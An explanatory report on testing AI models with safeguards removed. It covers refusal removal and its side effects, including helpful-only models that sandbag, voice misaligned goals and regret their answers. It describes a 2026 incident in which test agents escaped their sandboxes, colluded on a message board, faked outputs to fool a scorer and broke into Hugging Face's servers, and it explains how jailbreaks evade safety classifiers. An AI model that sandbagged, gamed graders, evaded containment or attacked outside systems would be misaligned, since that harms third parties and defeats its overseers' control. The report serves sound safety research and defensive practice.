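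The product is a rough measure. A model that guesses at random among four options gets 25% right, so one that knows nothing but complies with every request scores 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues also acknowledge that models may do worse on the dangerous questions than on the mild ones, in which case the product overstates the danger.

Their result on writing quality matters more for anyone making a helpful-only model. The researchers asked 100 harmless trivia questions and had Claude 3.5 Haiku grade the open-ended answers. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 percentage points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models, while ablated models scored about the same as the originals. This damage had not appeared in the multiple-choice scores. The fine-tuning was crude, and some versions used as few as 50 examples. The team also couldn't run ablation on the 405-billion-parameter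 model.

A developer with more resources can do better. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss-120b, a model the company was about to release for download, for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and when the training settings were mildly adjusted, the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science.

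Wallace and colleagues then tried to raise the model's dangerous abilities further, imagining an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars of computing. Trying to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. Even a model that never refuses may need tools, specialist training or repeated attempts to reach its best score.

In biology, the team trained the model on specialist data and on using a web browser. One test required long written answers about the stages of a biological attack. The release model scored about zero because it refused, and human experts scored roughly 20%. The fine-tuned model beat the experts on this test but fell short of them at finding errors in laboratory protocols. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser.

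In cybersecurity, the original model never refused a test task, so there were no refusals to remove. Fine-tuning raised scores on professional-level hacking puzzles by less than the margin of error, and no version solved a simulated network attack without hints. Three other elicitation methods each added at most four percentage points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon. Using a helpful-only version can therefore change the result completely or not at all, depending on whether the original model refuses tasks in that field.

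OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach its "High" level of danger in either field. That conclusion was about a 2025 model, and Wallace and colleagues warn that their training data was small and their tools simple, so a better-equipped attacker might have got more out of the model.

### Side effects on behaviour

The 2025 studies measured knowledge, compliance and quality but not how removing refusals changes a model's general behaviour. The MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers examined this in their 2026 study by testing five existing helpful-only models: versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B called Jinx, and an ablated Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

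| Problem | Helpful-only models affected |
|---|---|
| Refuses some harmful requests | Sonnet 4.5, and Opus 4.5 to some extent |
| Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Jinx often, Sonnet 4 rarely, ablated Qwen |
| Regrets complying when asked about it | Jinx, Sonnet 4.5 |
| Agrees with users' delusions | Jinx, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5, ablated Qwen |
| Sandbags more than the ordinary version | Opus 4.5 |
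| Ignores a system prompt telling it to refuse harmful requests | Most of the five |
| Gives the Chinese Communist Party's line | Jinx, ablated Qwen |

This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad bad effects. On eight open-ended questions that researchers commonly use to detect it, Jinx's answers included suggestions of dangerous or criminal acts, wishes for world domination, and sometimes an invented system instruction to "ignore human laws and values". Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users more. That wish is an understandable result of training that punishes refusal, but it would be dangerous in a very capable model.

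OpenAI reported a similar result a year earlier in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). A helpful-only GPT-4o scored 7% on the paper's measure of misalignment before any further fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on some harmless data raised the score to as much as about 21%. A developer who adds specialist training to a helpful-only model, as Wallace and colleagues did, should therefore retest its behaviour afterwards.

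Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 answered harmful requests, then often called their answers inappropriate when the user asked about them. The researchers infer that these models learned to comply without a consistent character behind it. This is a warning sign for a capability test because a model that still disapproves of a task might not put full effort into it.

The sandbagging test gave the model a goal in the system prompt, then a document suggesting that a high score on simple arithmetic would get in the way of that goal. The ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the set-up as a test and dismissed it. The helpful-only version reasoned that the goal came first and deliberately got answers wrong much more often than the ordinary version. The other helpful-only models sandbagged as often as their ordinary versions or less often. The helpful-only Opus 4.5 seems to have sandbagged because it was too obedient,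 not because it had plans of its own, so testers should avoid system prompts that give the model any reason to do badly.

A test that counts only refusals can also mislead, as the questions about China show. The researchers measured how often each model refused a question that is politically sensitive in China or answered it from the party's point of view. With reasoning switched on, the ordinary Qwen3.5 did one or the other 93.5% of the time (72.5% party-line answers and 21% refusals). After ablation, the figure was 96.5%, all of it party-line answers. Jinx scored 55%. The helpful-only versions of Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 both scored zero, and Sonnet 4 scored 6.7%, with wide margins of error. The ablated Qwen gave propaganda instead of candid answers, but a test that counts only refusals would rate it a success. Such a test could miss the same problem in biology if a model had learned to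 give misleading answers about dangerous subjects.

### Control runs and a partial repair

The researchers didn't know how most of the five models had been made, so they trained their own. They fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models, then used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with harmful requests, adding maths problems to preserve ability. These models had most of the same faults. They showed some misalignment, which generally increased during training, as well as regret, flattery and disregard for system prompts that told them to refuse.

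Any fine-tuning can disturb a model, so the researchers also ran controls that replaced the compliance examples with an equal amount of harmless data. Those models still refused harmful requests and showed no severe misalignment, which suggests the compliance examples were the cause. The controls covered only the fine-tuning stage, so they don't show what the reinforcement learning contributed.

The wording of the examples also matters. The researchers trained one Qwen model on harmful answers from three sources, keeping the requests the same, and the amount of misalignment differed, though they call these experiments cursory. In the informal week-long comparison, plain, neutral answers caused much less misalignment than eager or obedient ones. If that holds up, a developer could avoid some of the damage by changing only the tone of the training examples.

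The researchers' main fix was to train the model to have a consistent character. They wrote a constitution for a helpful-only model and added conversations about it to the training. In a second version, they also trained the model on invented documents based on the constitution. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) had used such documents in *Model Spec Midtraining* to influence what models learn from later training. Two of their models went through identical alignment training but adopted different values, because they had first been trained on documents about different specifications.

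Character training reduced misalignment and regret, made the models more likely to follow a system prompt that told them to refuse, and reduced censorship in the Qwen models. Compliance with harmful requests stayed high. The researchers also looked for misalignment that appears only after a trigger, for example by asking about power just after the model had answered a harmful request. These triggers raised misalignment slightly in the models trained on documents, but it stayed well below the level in other helpful-only models.

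Some faults remained. The repaired models still often agreed with delusions, although the researchers had trained against this. They behaved worse with reasoning switched off, and often described themselves as trained to be harmless. Their replies were also colder. When a user mentioned a bereavement and then asked about something else, many models answered the question without expressing sympathy. A system prompt asking for compassion partly corrected this.

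The models trained on documents also sandbagged far more than either the ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones. Some sandbagged even when they had been given no goal, and made up their own, such as getting deployed or avoiding having knowledge removed. Sandbagging is worse for a capability test than regret or coldness because it directly lowers the score. The version trained only on conversations is therefore probably the better choice for testers.

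### Anthropic's helpful-only snapshots

Anthropic found that its helpful-only version of Mythos 5 sometimes considered refusing harmful or dual-use biology tasks, or not trying very hard. To see how common this was, the company had an older model, Claude Mythos Preview, grade 2,440 transcripts for refusal, deliberate inaccuracy and low effort. Of these, 1,700 came from the helpful-only model's biology tests. Researchers then read the nine transcripts that scored above a low threshold.

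Eight of the nine transcripts came from the helpful-only model, about 0.5% of its 1,700. In six of the eight, it considered refusing and then made a full effort. In the other two, it had to design DNA that would get past gene-synthesis companies' checks, and it wrote in its reasoning that it would not try too hard to evade them. In the ninth transcript, another model declined to game a benchmark.

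Anthropic gives three reasons for thinking that this hesitation did not significantly affect its conclusions:

- The model's doubts did not seem to lead to refusals or materially worse work.
- The model readily pointed out the limitations of its answers, so experts working with it would have noticed any holding back and could have overcome it.
- Several of the most important tests involved harmless tasks, which gave the model no reason to hesitate.

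The first reason is weaker than it looks. In the two screening cases, Anthropic says that trying harder to evade the checks makes the DNA less likely to assemble properly, so it couldn't tell whether the model's restraint had made its answers worse. Anthropic also never directly compared the helpful-only version with the final Mythos 5, and only expected their dangerous abilities to be "broadly similar".

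One score shows why that comparison matters. On a long virology task, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5 scored 0.77, below the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable and the 0.81 that Mythos Preview scored. Anthropic attributes the drop to shorter answers that left out small steps the graders rewarded, not to a real loss of ability. That may well be right, but a model that was still holding back might also leave out practical steps. In one of the transcripts that Anthropic published from the screening test, the helpful-only model wrote a reminder to keep some operational details brief.

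Anthropic's second reason makes sense for expert red teaming, where a specialist can challenge an answer that lacks detail. It doesn't apply to an automated test, because the scoring program can't prompt the model to try again.

The third reason is the strongest. Anthropic already treated Mythos 5 as able to help people with basic training make known weapons, so a higher score on those tests wouldn't have changed its decision. The harder question was whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. The automated tests of this used the final model, as did an exercise in which pairs of biologists and AI specialists designed defences against a crop disease.

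This reason was less convincing by September. People in the human-run tests of Mythos 5.1 generally used the helpful-only snapshot. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace rare experts, partly because the model accepted whatever framing users gave it, presented optimistic plans and reassured users about obstacles until they objected. Those faults resemble the flattery that the MATS and Anthropic Fellows researchers found in helpful-only models. Anthropic suspects that they were somewhat worse in the helpful-only version and says this modestly reduces its confidence. It still considers the results relevant because it saw similar weaknesses in the final Mythos 5.1. It is still unclear how much better the experts would have done with a model that had the final version's judgement and no refusals.

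Anthropic repeated the transcript check on 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1. None scored above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging, and the only odd one had broken down into gibberish. Finding no cases in 500 is still compatible with a true rate of about 0.6%, slightly above the June rate, so the result doesn't show that the problem is gone. The model did occasionally refuse or underperform in biology, so either the sample missed those cases or the grader didn't count them as sandbagging.

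In June, Anthropic had also run about 1,450 automated investigations of the helpful-only Mythos 5's general behaviour. The helpful-only model kept the final model's very low rate of misaligned actions, so severe misalignment like Jinx's is not inevitable. The biggest changes were in its apparent wellbeing and its consistency. It would say that an AI shouldn't help with misuse, but then help anyway, much as Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 complied and then expressed regret.

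### Finding and correcting for leftover refusals

Before using a helpful-only model, a tester should count its refusals on the questions in the test itself. General sets of harmful requests are a poor substitute because they mostly concern ordinary crime, which is why *The Safety Gap Toolkit* includes its own questions on weapons and cyberattacks. The count should include answers that leave out a crucial step or show deliberately low effort. Fine-tuned models sometimes answer harmful questions with incoherent text, which isn't a refusal and doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

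Suppose a model answers 54 of 100 questions correctly, gets 36 wrong and refuses 10. Its raw score is 54%, but it got 60% of the 90 questions it answered right. If it would have done equally well on the refused questions, its corrected score is 60%. The corrected score would be 54% if it knew none of the refused answers and 64% if it knew all of them.

If p is the share of refused questions the model would have got right, the corrected score is c + pr, where c is the share of all questions it answered correctly (0.54 here) and r is the share it refused (0.10). Nobody knows p, so a tester should report the range from 54% to 64% as well as the estimate of 60%. If the refused questions are harder and the model would have got only 30% of them right, the corrected score is 57%. On questions with four options, guessing alone would bring p to about 0.25, so the lowest realistic score is 56.5%.

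If the threshold lies between 54% and 64%, the tester has to find out whether the model can answer the ten refused questions correctly, perhaps by asking again until it answers or by reading its answer probabilities. Wallace and colleagues used repeated sampling and jailbreaks to get answers from rival models that refused. The 54% to 64% range covers only the uncertainty from refusals, and with 100 questions, sampling error adds about 10 points in each direction.

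The range is always as wide as the refusal rate. OpenAI's older model o3 refused only 0.7% of the time in cyber tests, so Wallace and colleagues used the ordinary version. But when outside groups tested the public Claude Fable 5, safeguards interfered with too many tasks for this kind of correction to help. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 refused about 35% of the long computer tasks in Agents' Last Exam, which would make the range about 35 points wide.

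The outside groups dealt with this in different ways. Vals AI, a testing company, published one set of scores that counted refusals as failures and another that included answers from the fallback model. Artificial Analysis, another evaluator, published only blended scores, which include the fallback answers and therefore measure the product rather than Fable 5's own ability. The Agents' Last Exam team also compared models on just the tasks that Fable 5 had completed without a fallback. That comparison is fair for those tasks, but it doesn't measure ability in biology and cybersecurity, where Vals AI reported that nearly every question was refused.

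### Checking ability, effort and other snapshots

Once refusals are rare, the next step is to check whether the helpful-only model matches the release model on harmless tasks. These tasks should be close to the dangerous field, such as troubleshooting a routine laboratory procedure, and should include written answers, because the fine-tuned Llama models lost quality in ways that didn't show up in multiple-choice tests. The test also has to be large enough to detect a serious loss. If both models score about 80% on separate sets of 100 questions, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, which could hide one. With 1,000 questions each, the margin is about 3.5 points. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their results question by question usually narrows it further.

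Equal scores on harmless tasks don't rule out sandbagging on dangerous ones, so the tester should look for that next. Reading transcripts, as Anthropic did, catches a model that writes down its reluctance but can miss one that doesn't. Using a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words, Anthropic found cases where an early snapshot of Mythos 5.1 seemed to recognise a test without mentioning it. A more direct check is to give the model the same questions with and without a reason to do badly, as in the arithmetic experiment. If the score falls when the reason appears, the model is able and willing to hold back. A steady score is weaker evidence against sandbagging, because the model might hold back for a reason the tester didn't think of.

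The last check is to run the same tests on several snapshots, including the release model. If the release model scores clearly higher on questions that both versions answer, the helpful-only results understate the model's ability. The tester should then report the higher score and find out whether the helpful-only snapshot was taken too early or its compliance training damaged its abilities. If the helpful-only version scores higher, the release model may be performing below its ability without openly refusing.

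Comparing the helpful-only model with the release model on automated tests requires little more than computing time. The comparison is harder in expert red teaming, since the release model will refuse much of the work. However, Anthropic could give each version to different teams in its crop-disease exercise, which is harmless enough for the release model to attempt. That would show directly whether the helpful-only version gives biologists worse advice.

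## Running tests with safeguards off without causing harm

A model that can use its full ability in a test may also use it outside the test. In a written biology test, the main danger is that someone misuses the answers. In a cyber test, the model gets a computer, tools and sometimes days to break into a target. If that computer has any route to the internet, the model can attack real systems, by mistake or because they hold something useful for the task.

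The weights need protecting too, because someone who steals a helpful-only model doesn't have to train the refusals out of it. Employees could misuse the model by asking for help that the company's product would block. The abuse monitoring that covers customers won't catch this unless the developer also records internal use.

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed the attack, so it reveals little about theft or misuse by staff. But both companies and a team of outside researchers have published accounts that show in unusual detail how a test can cause harm.

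### The attack on Hugging Face

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, a model receives a program with a known vulnerability and must produce a working attack that retrieves a secret string, the "flag". From 7 July, OpenAI ran the test with tens of thousands of agents, copies of a model that each used software tools to work on one task. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages.

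Two models took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, according to the outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). OpenAI had trained this model for persistence and for teamwork between agents, and never meant to release it. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

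OpenAI had switched off the production classifiers that block risky cyber requests to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents also ran without the products' system prompts and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent takes them. OpenAI did monitor models' written reasoning, but mainly when its own staff used them for coding.

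It is less clear how much harmlessness training the models had. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described both as having "reduced cyber refusals", which could mean that their training was changed or only that the classifiers were off. Wijk and colleagues understood that neither was a helpful-only model, and described Sol as the public model with its cyber classifiers off. OpenAI redacted some details of how it trained the research model, so outsiders can't tell how readily that model would normally refuse.

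| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs leave each other notes on the shared service and reach the internet. An internal team notices some of this. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. They decide not to stop it. |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload the service. Staff discover that agents had taken administrator control of it, rebuild it and resume testing. |
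| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board on the service. |
| 10 July | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which then shuts them out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own network leads staff to the agents. |
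| 20–21 July | OpenAI connects the two cases, tells Hugging Face and makes a public statement. |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and gained administrator access to a computing cluster. They downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets. The agents also used four accounts on other companies' services. They then gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters between 13 and 19 July.

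Hugging Face detected the intrusion first, using a system that sorts security alerts with a language model. It counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its agents' role on 20 July, nine days after they first broke in.

Safeguards on commercial models slowed Hugging Face's analysis of the attack by blocking its requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, on its own computers. It suspected that the attacker was using either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted downloadable one, and didn't consider that the attack might have come from a developer's own safety test.

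### Where the accounts differ

In its first statement, OpenAI described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, agents had found a general way to produce the correct flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would check how they got each flag. OpenAI's version didn't check this, so the agents could have scored full marks by submitting the flags they already had, and breaking into Hugging Face gained them nothing.

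The researchers had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. Learning about the scorer was the main motive for about 60% and finding solutions or records for about 30%, though the researchers say the two motives are hard to separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) later acknowledged the agents' preoccupation with the scorer, so the companies and the outside researchers now differ mostly in emphasis. The finding suggests that hiding the answers more carefully would not have been enough.

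The disagreement about the records is more serious. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it saw to falsify commands' outputs affected the logs that its graders and monitors read. Wijk and colleagues found false outputs planted by agents in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. These were small, obvious trials in which the agents were trying to fool the scorer, not people. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors read a different record, but the reports don't establish whether they did. A tester should assume that an agent with enough control of its sandbox can falsify the sandbox's output.

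The outside assessment also has limits. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and could not read most of the transcripts, since many ran to millions of tokens. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although it was one of the two models under investigation. They found that Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Their remit did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, so the only evidence on that comes from OpenAI.

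### Three causes

The harm required models with a tendency to go out of bounds, safeguards too weak to restrain them, and a sandbox they could escape. The published evidence only partly separates these causes.

The best evidence on missing safeguards comes from a test that OpenAI built afterwards to measure how often a model attacks out-of-scope systems while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, replacing the plain prompts OpenAI uses for research models with the system prompt and surrounding software of its products could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. This is useful because OpenAI changed the set-up and measured the result, but it didn't publish the original rate, name the model or test the prompt separately from the software.

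OpenAI also says that its production classifiers would have flagged the dangerous outputs. That is probably true, but it doesn't help a tester much, because ExploitGym requires working attacks and effective classifiers would have blocked the test itself. In the runs that OpenAI checked, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. This result is more useful because a reviewer can in principle allow an attack on the test program and stop one on another company's server.

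The missing cyber safeguards can't be the whole explanation, because the same behaviour had appeared in ordinary work. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet from linked files that it couldn't open. It tried to break into the shared service to get online, although nothing in the task called for hacking. OpenAI later found that during one of the training runs used to produce the research model, agents probed like this more often, and more often shared data when they should have worked alone. Some of the cheating had earned rewards, which made it more likely to recur.

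Most of the agents also recognised the attack as out of scope. One wrote in its reasoning, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents already established on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent identified the activity as malicious and stayed out, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it counted as social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

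The test made these tendencies worse. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with more reasoning time were also more likely to join the message board, and OpenAI had given some agents far more time than its products allow.

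Weak isolation is the easiest cause to establish, since agents with no route to the internet could not have reached Hugging Face. The shared service also let the agents pool their discoveries. About 1,200 used the message board and 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had fixed one weakness when it rebuilt the service on 6 July, but two days later the agents were back online through another.

In August, OpenAI (2026) reported two other incidents from that summer that help to separate the causes. Irregular, the security company that later tested Astra, told models that they had no internet access, but had misconfigured the environment so that they did. A fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the site, apparently treating it as part of the exercise. The isolation had failed, but the model was following its instructions.

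The UK AI Security Institute deliberately turned internet access on and the cyber classifiers off. It found 19 events in which agents went beyond the test, two involving Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. It had told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet, and it thinks this omission may have contributed. Since the internet access was intentional, these events point to the models' tendencies and unclear instructions. Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

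Nobody has published an experiment that varies the model's training while keeping the sandbox and prompts the same, so it isn't known how much the research model's training was to blame. Outsiders can't run such an experiment on that model because OpenAI has restricted access to it.

### What the incident says about released systems

The attack doesn't show that a customer's coding assistant is likely to break into other companies. The main model was never for sale, and the agents had an unusual combination of impossible tasks, long working times and a way to recruit each other. Customers also get the system prompts and checks that were missing in the test.

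Sol is a public product and its agents took an active part, so the incident matters outside the laboratory. One agent repeated an attack that gave it control of a process on a Hugging Face server, and others copied rows from private datasets. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction also leaves some risk. If a model attacked outside systems in half of its hardest runs, a hundredfold cut would still leave attacks in one run in 200. Ordinary tasks should produce far fewer attacks, but OpenAI has not published a rate for them.

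The incident better indicates what could happen when someone runs a capable downloaded model with a short prompt and no outside checks. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

### Precautions adopted since July

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July, it had shut down all known work with the research model's family and locked the weights, but on 29 July it found one more snapshot and shut that down too. It moved the affected snapshots into restricted storage, removed the copies in their original locations, and began changing the encryption keys. The late discovery shows why a developer needs a complete list of its snapshots before a test starts.

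OpenAI now requires risky model-written code to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls. High-risk runs can't reach the internet, even indirectly through another internal system. OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment and is isolating, restricting or replacing other shared services. These changes caused delays. According to Axios, OpenAI paused training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, and in mid-August many projects were still waiting to meet the new security standard.

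OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, and wants to cover every run in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying event, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the run. It is still building a system that would stop a test automatically if nobody responds.

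OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI had improved its monitors with hindsight from this incident. Better detection would not have been enough in June, when staff received an alert and let the run continue. The new rule for pausing is probably the more important change, because staff now need a reason to continue a run instead of a reason to stop it.

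Finally, OpenAI plans to test models for misaligned behaviour throughout their development, including models that only its staff will use. It will also set thresholds for intervening during training. Previously, a model could be persistent, skilled at hacking and inclined to cheat, and still go into a large cyber test because nobody intended to release it.

### Which safeguards can stay on

A capability test only works if the model attempts the task, so testers have to turn off the safeguards that prevent this, but they can leave most of the others on.

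| Safeguard | Setting for the test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness training | Keep it unless refusals lower the score | Neither July model was helpful-only, and both attempted the cyber tasks |
| Classifiers | Record flags without blocking | Blocking ends the task, but a silent flag leaves the answer unchanged |
| System prompt that sets limits | On, after checking its effect on the score | It may greatly reduce attacks on outside systems |
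| Auto-review | On for anything outside the test's scope | The model still has to be free to attack the intended target |
| Monitoring of reasoning and actions | On | It affects the score only if someone stops the run |
| Network isolation | On | Testers can install most tools beforehand |

In a hacking test, a cyber classifier will flag almost every step, so alarms should depend on the target of an action as well as its type. Testers should take the most care with the system prompt. OpenAI hasn't reported whether its production prompt changes ExploitGym scores, so a tester should run a sample of tasks with and without it. If the scores match, there is no good reason to leave the prompt out.

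Isolation also makes the score more accurate. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted flags agents obtained by cheating, so a leaky sandbox could have made the models look better at exploiting programs than they were.

### An order of work for a safe run

These steps are based on the precautions above and the mistakes that the incidents exposed. They are written for a cyber test, but steps 2, 7 and 8 apply to any helpful-only model.

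1. **Set the scope.** Write down which systems the model may attack, how it may use any internet access, which safeguards will be off and who can stop the run. Put the limits in the model's instructions, and check that no fictional target shares a name with a real one.
2. **Secure the weights.** List every snapshot, encrypt it and give access only to named people for the length of the test. Record their prompts, and have someone outside the test team review them.
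3. **Check the tasks.** Run tasks that no model has solved separately, under closer watch, and give the model an accepted way to report that a task is impossible.
4. **Test the model's tendencies.** Before the full run, put the model in a sealed environment with decoy systems, using the same prompts and working time. If it attacks the decoys, strengthen the safeguards or postpone the test.
5. **Attack the sandbox.** Have security staff and a strong model look for ways out, including through services that several sandboxes share. Give each sandbox its own credentials.
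6. **Start small.** Run a few agents, read their transcripts, and only then add more agents and longer working times.
7. **Monitor from outside.** Keep records where the model can't change them. Give the person on call the authority to stop the run, and make stopping the default when an alert remains unexplained.
8. **Clean up.** Revoke credentials, delete the environment and lock the snapshot away again. On 19 July, a different OpenAI model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.
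9. **Prepare for an escape.** Decide in advance who will warn the owners of affected systems, and have a model ready that can analyse attack data. Even the outside researchers at OpenAI ran into its cyber classifiers until the company lifted them.

When staff stop a run, the score is uncertain in the same way as when a model refuses, so the tester should report a range for stopped runs too and give the reason for each stop. Otherwise, a model whose runs were stopped because it kept trying to escape would appear less capable than one that stayed within bounds.

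## How safety classifiers decide what to block

Testers turn classifiers off to find out what a model can do. In the finished product, classifiers are on and have to sort millions of conversations, almost all harmless, while users wait for answers. A classifier can fail by letting dangerous help through or by blocking a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about a lab result. It also costs money to run, because it has to read every conversation to find the few harmful ones.

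### From written rules to a score

The method in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts with written rules that list the kinds of content a classifier should allow or block. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Anthropic calls these rules a constitution, but they are separate from the document that describes how Claude should behave.

Anthropic then had Claude write many requests and answers for each kind of content. The researchers translated these examples into other languages and rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also added a fixed set of harmless questions from a contractor, so that the classifiers would learn not to block ordinary questions.

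The system uses two classifiers trained on this material, one to check the user's request and one to check the model's answer. Each scores how likely its text is to be forbidden, and the system blocks anything that scores above a threshold.

The developer chooses the threshold. Lowering it catches more harmful requests but also flags more harmless ones, and reducing both errors at once requires a better classifier. For example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 might raise recall (the share of harmful requests caught) from 90% to 97%, but also raise the false positive rate (the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged) from 1% to 4%.

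Written rules make a classifier easier to update. When a new kind of attack appears, or the classifier keeps blocking a harmless use, the developer can change the rules, generate new examples and retrain it.

An early prototype refused too many harmless questions to be usable. The first practical version, in early 2025, cut the share of automated jailbreak attempts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. It increased computation by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Anthropic says the rise in refusals was not statistically significant.

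### Judging the answer together with the question

Attackers later found ways to exploit the separation between the input and output checks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that scattered a forbidden request across a longer, harmless-looking text so that the input classifier didn't recognise it. Other attacks had the model answer in code words. An output classifier may mistake such an answer for a cookery recipe when it is really a chemical procedure, because it can't see the question, which would show what the code words mean.

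The researchers used an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. It first judges the request alone, then checks the answer in small batches as the model writes it, each time taking the whole conversation into account. The system stores its work on the earlier text so that it doesn't reprocess the conversation for every batch. The existing input classifier could do this job without special training.

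Human attackers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier less than half as often per attempt as in the separate classifiers. But it cost about 50% more to run, because a larger model now had to read every answer.

### A cheap screen before a costly check

Most conversations don't need a thorough check. Suppose a thorough check uses 50 units of computation per exchange. If a screen that uses 1 unit runs on every exchange and sends only 2% of them to the thorough check, the average is 1 + 0.02 × 50 = 2 units, 1/25 of what it would take to check everything thoroughly.

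It is acceptable for the screen to flag many harmless exchanges, since a flag only triggers the thorough check. Missing a harmful exchange is more serious, because it never reaches that check. If the screen catches 98% of harmful exchanges and the thorough check catches 97% of those, the system catches about 95%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their screen to flag the vast majority of known attacks, which sent about 10% of all traffic to the thorough check.

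The first screen was a small language model that cost about a third as much per use as the second stage. Because it ran on everything, it accounted for about 77% of the total cost. Saving much more would require a screen that cost almost nothing to run.

A probe reads activations that the main model has already computed while writing its answer. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant to get a number z, and converts z to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−z)). For one open model with 27 billion parameters, researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token (a word or part of a word). Even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

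Such a probe is hard to train because the label applies to the whole conversation, while the probe must score it as it unfolds. A harmful conversation and a harmless one may begin with the same sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% chance of harm on that shared opening, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers instead gave most weight to the points where the probe's harm scores were highest, so it could score the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens in training so that one odd word would not trigger a block.

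In the final system, the probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The system combines their scores as 0.55 × the probe's z + 0.45 × the classifier's z. If the probe's z is 2, which alone would mean an 88% chance of harm, and the classifier's z is −3, the combined score is −0.25, or about a 44% chance. Combining them works well because the mistakes of a probe and a separate classifier tend to overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

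| System | Computation (2025 design = 100) | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in sequence | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then language model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the researchers' own exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the 2025 design. To measure the refusal rate, the researchers ran the system in the background on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to the next stage, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or one exchange in 2,000.

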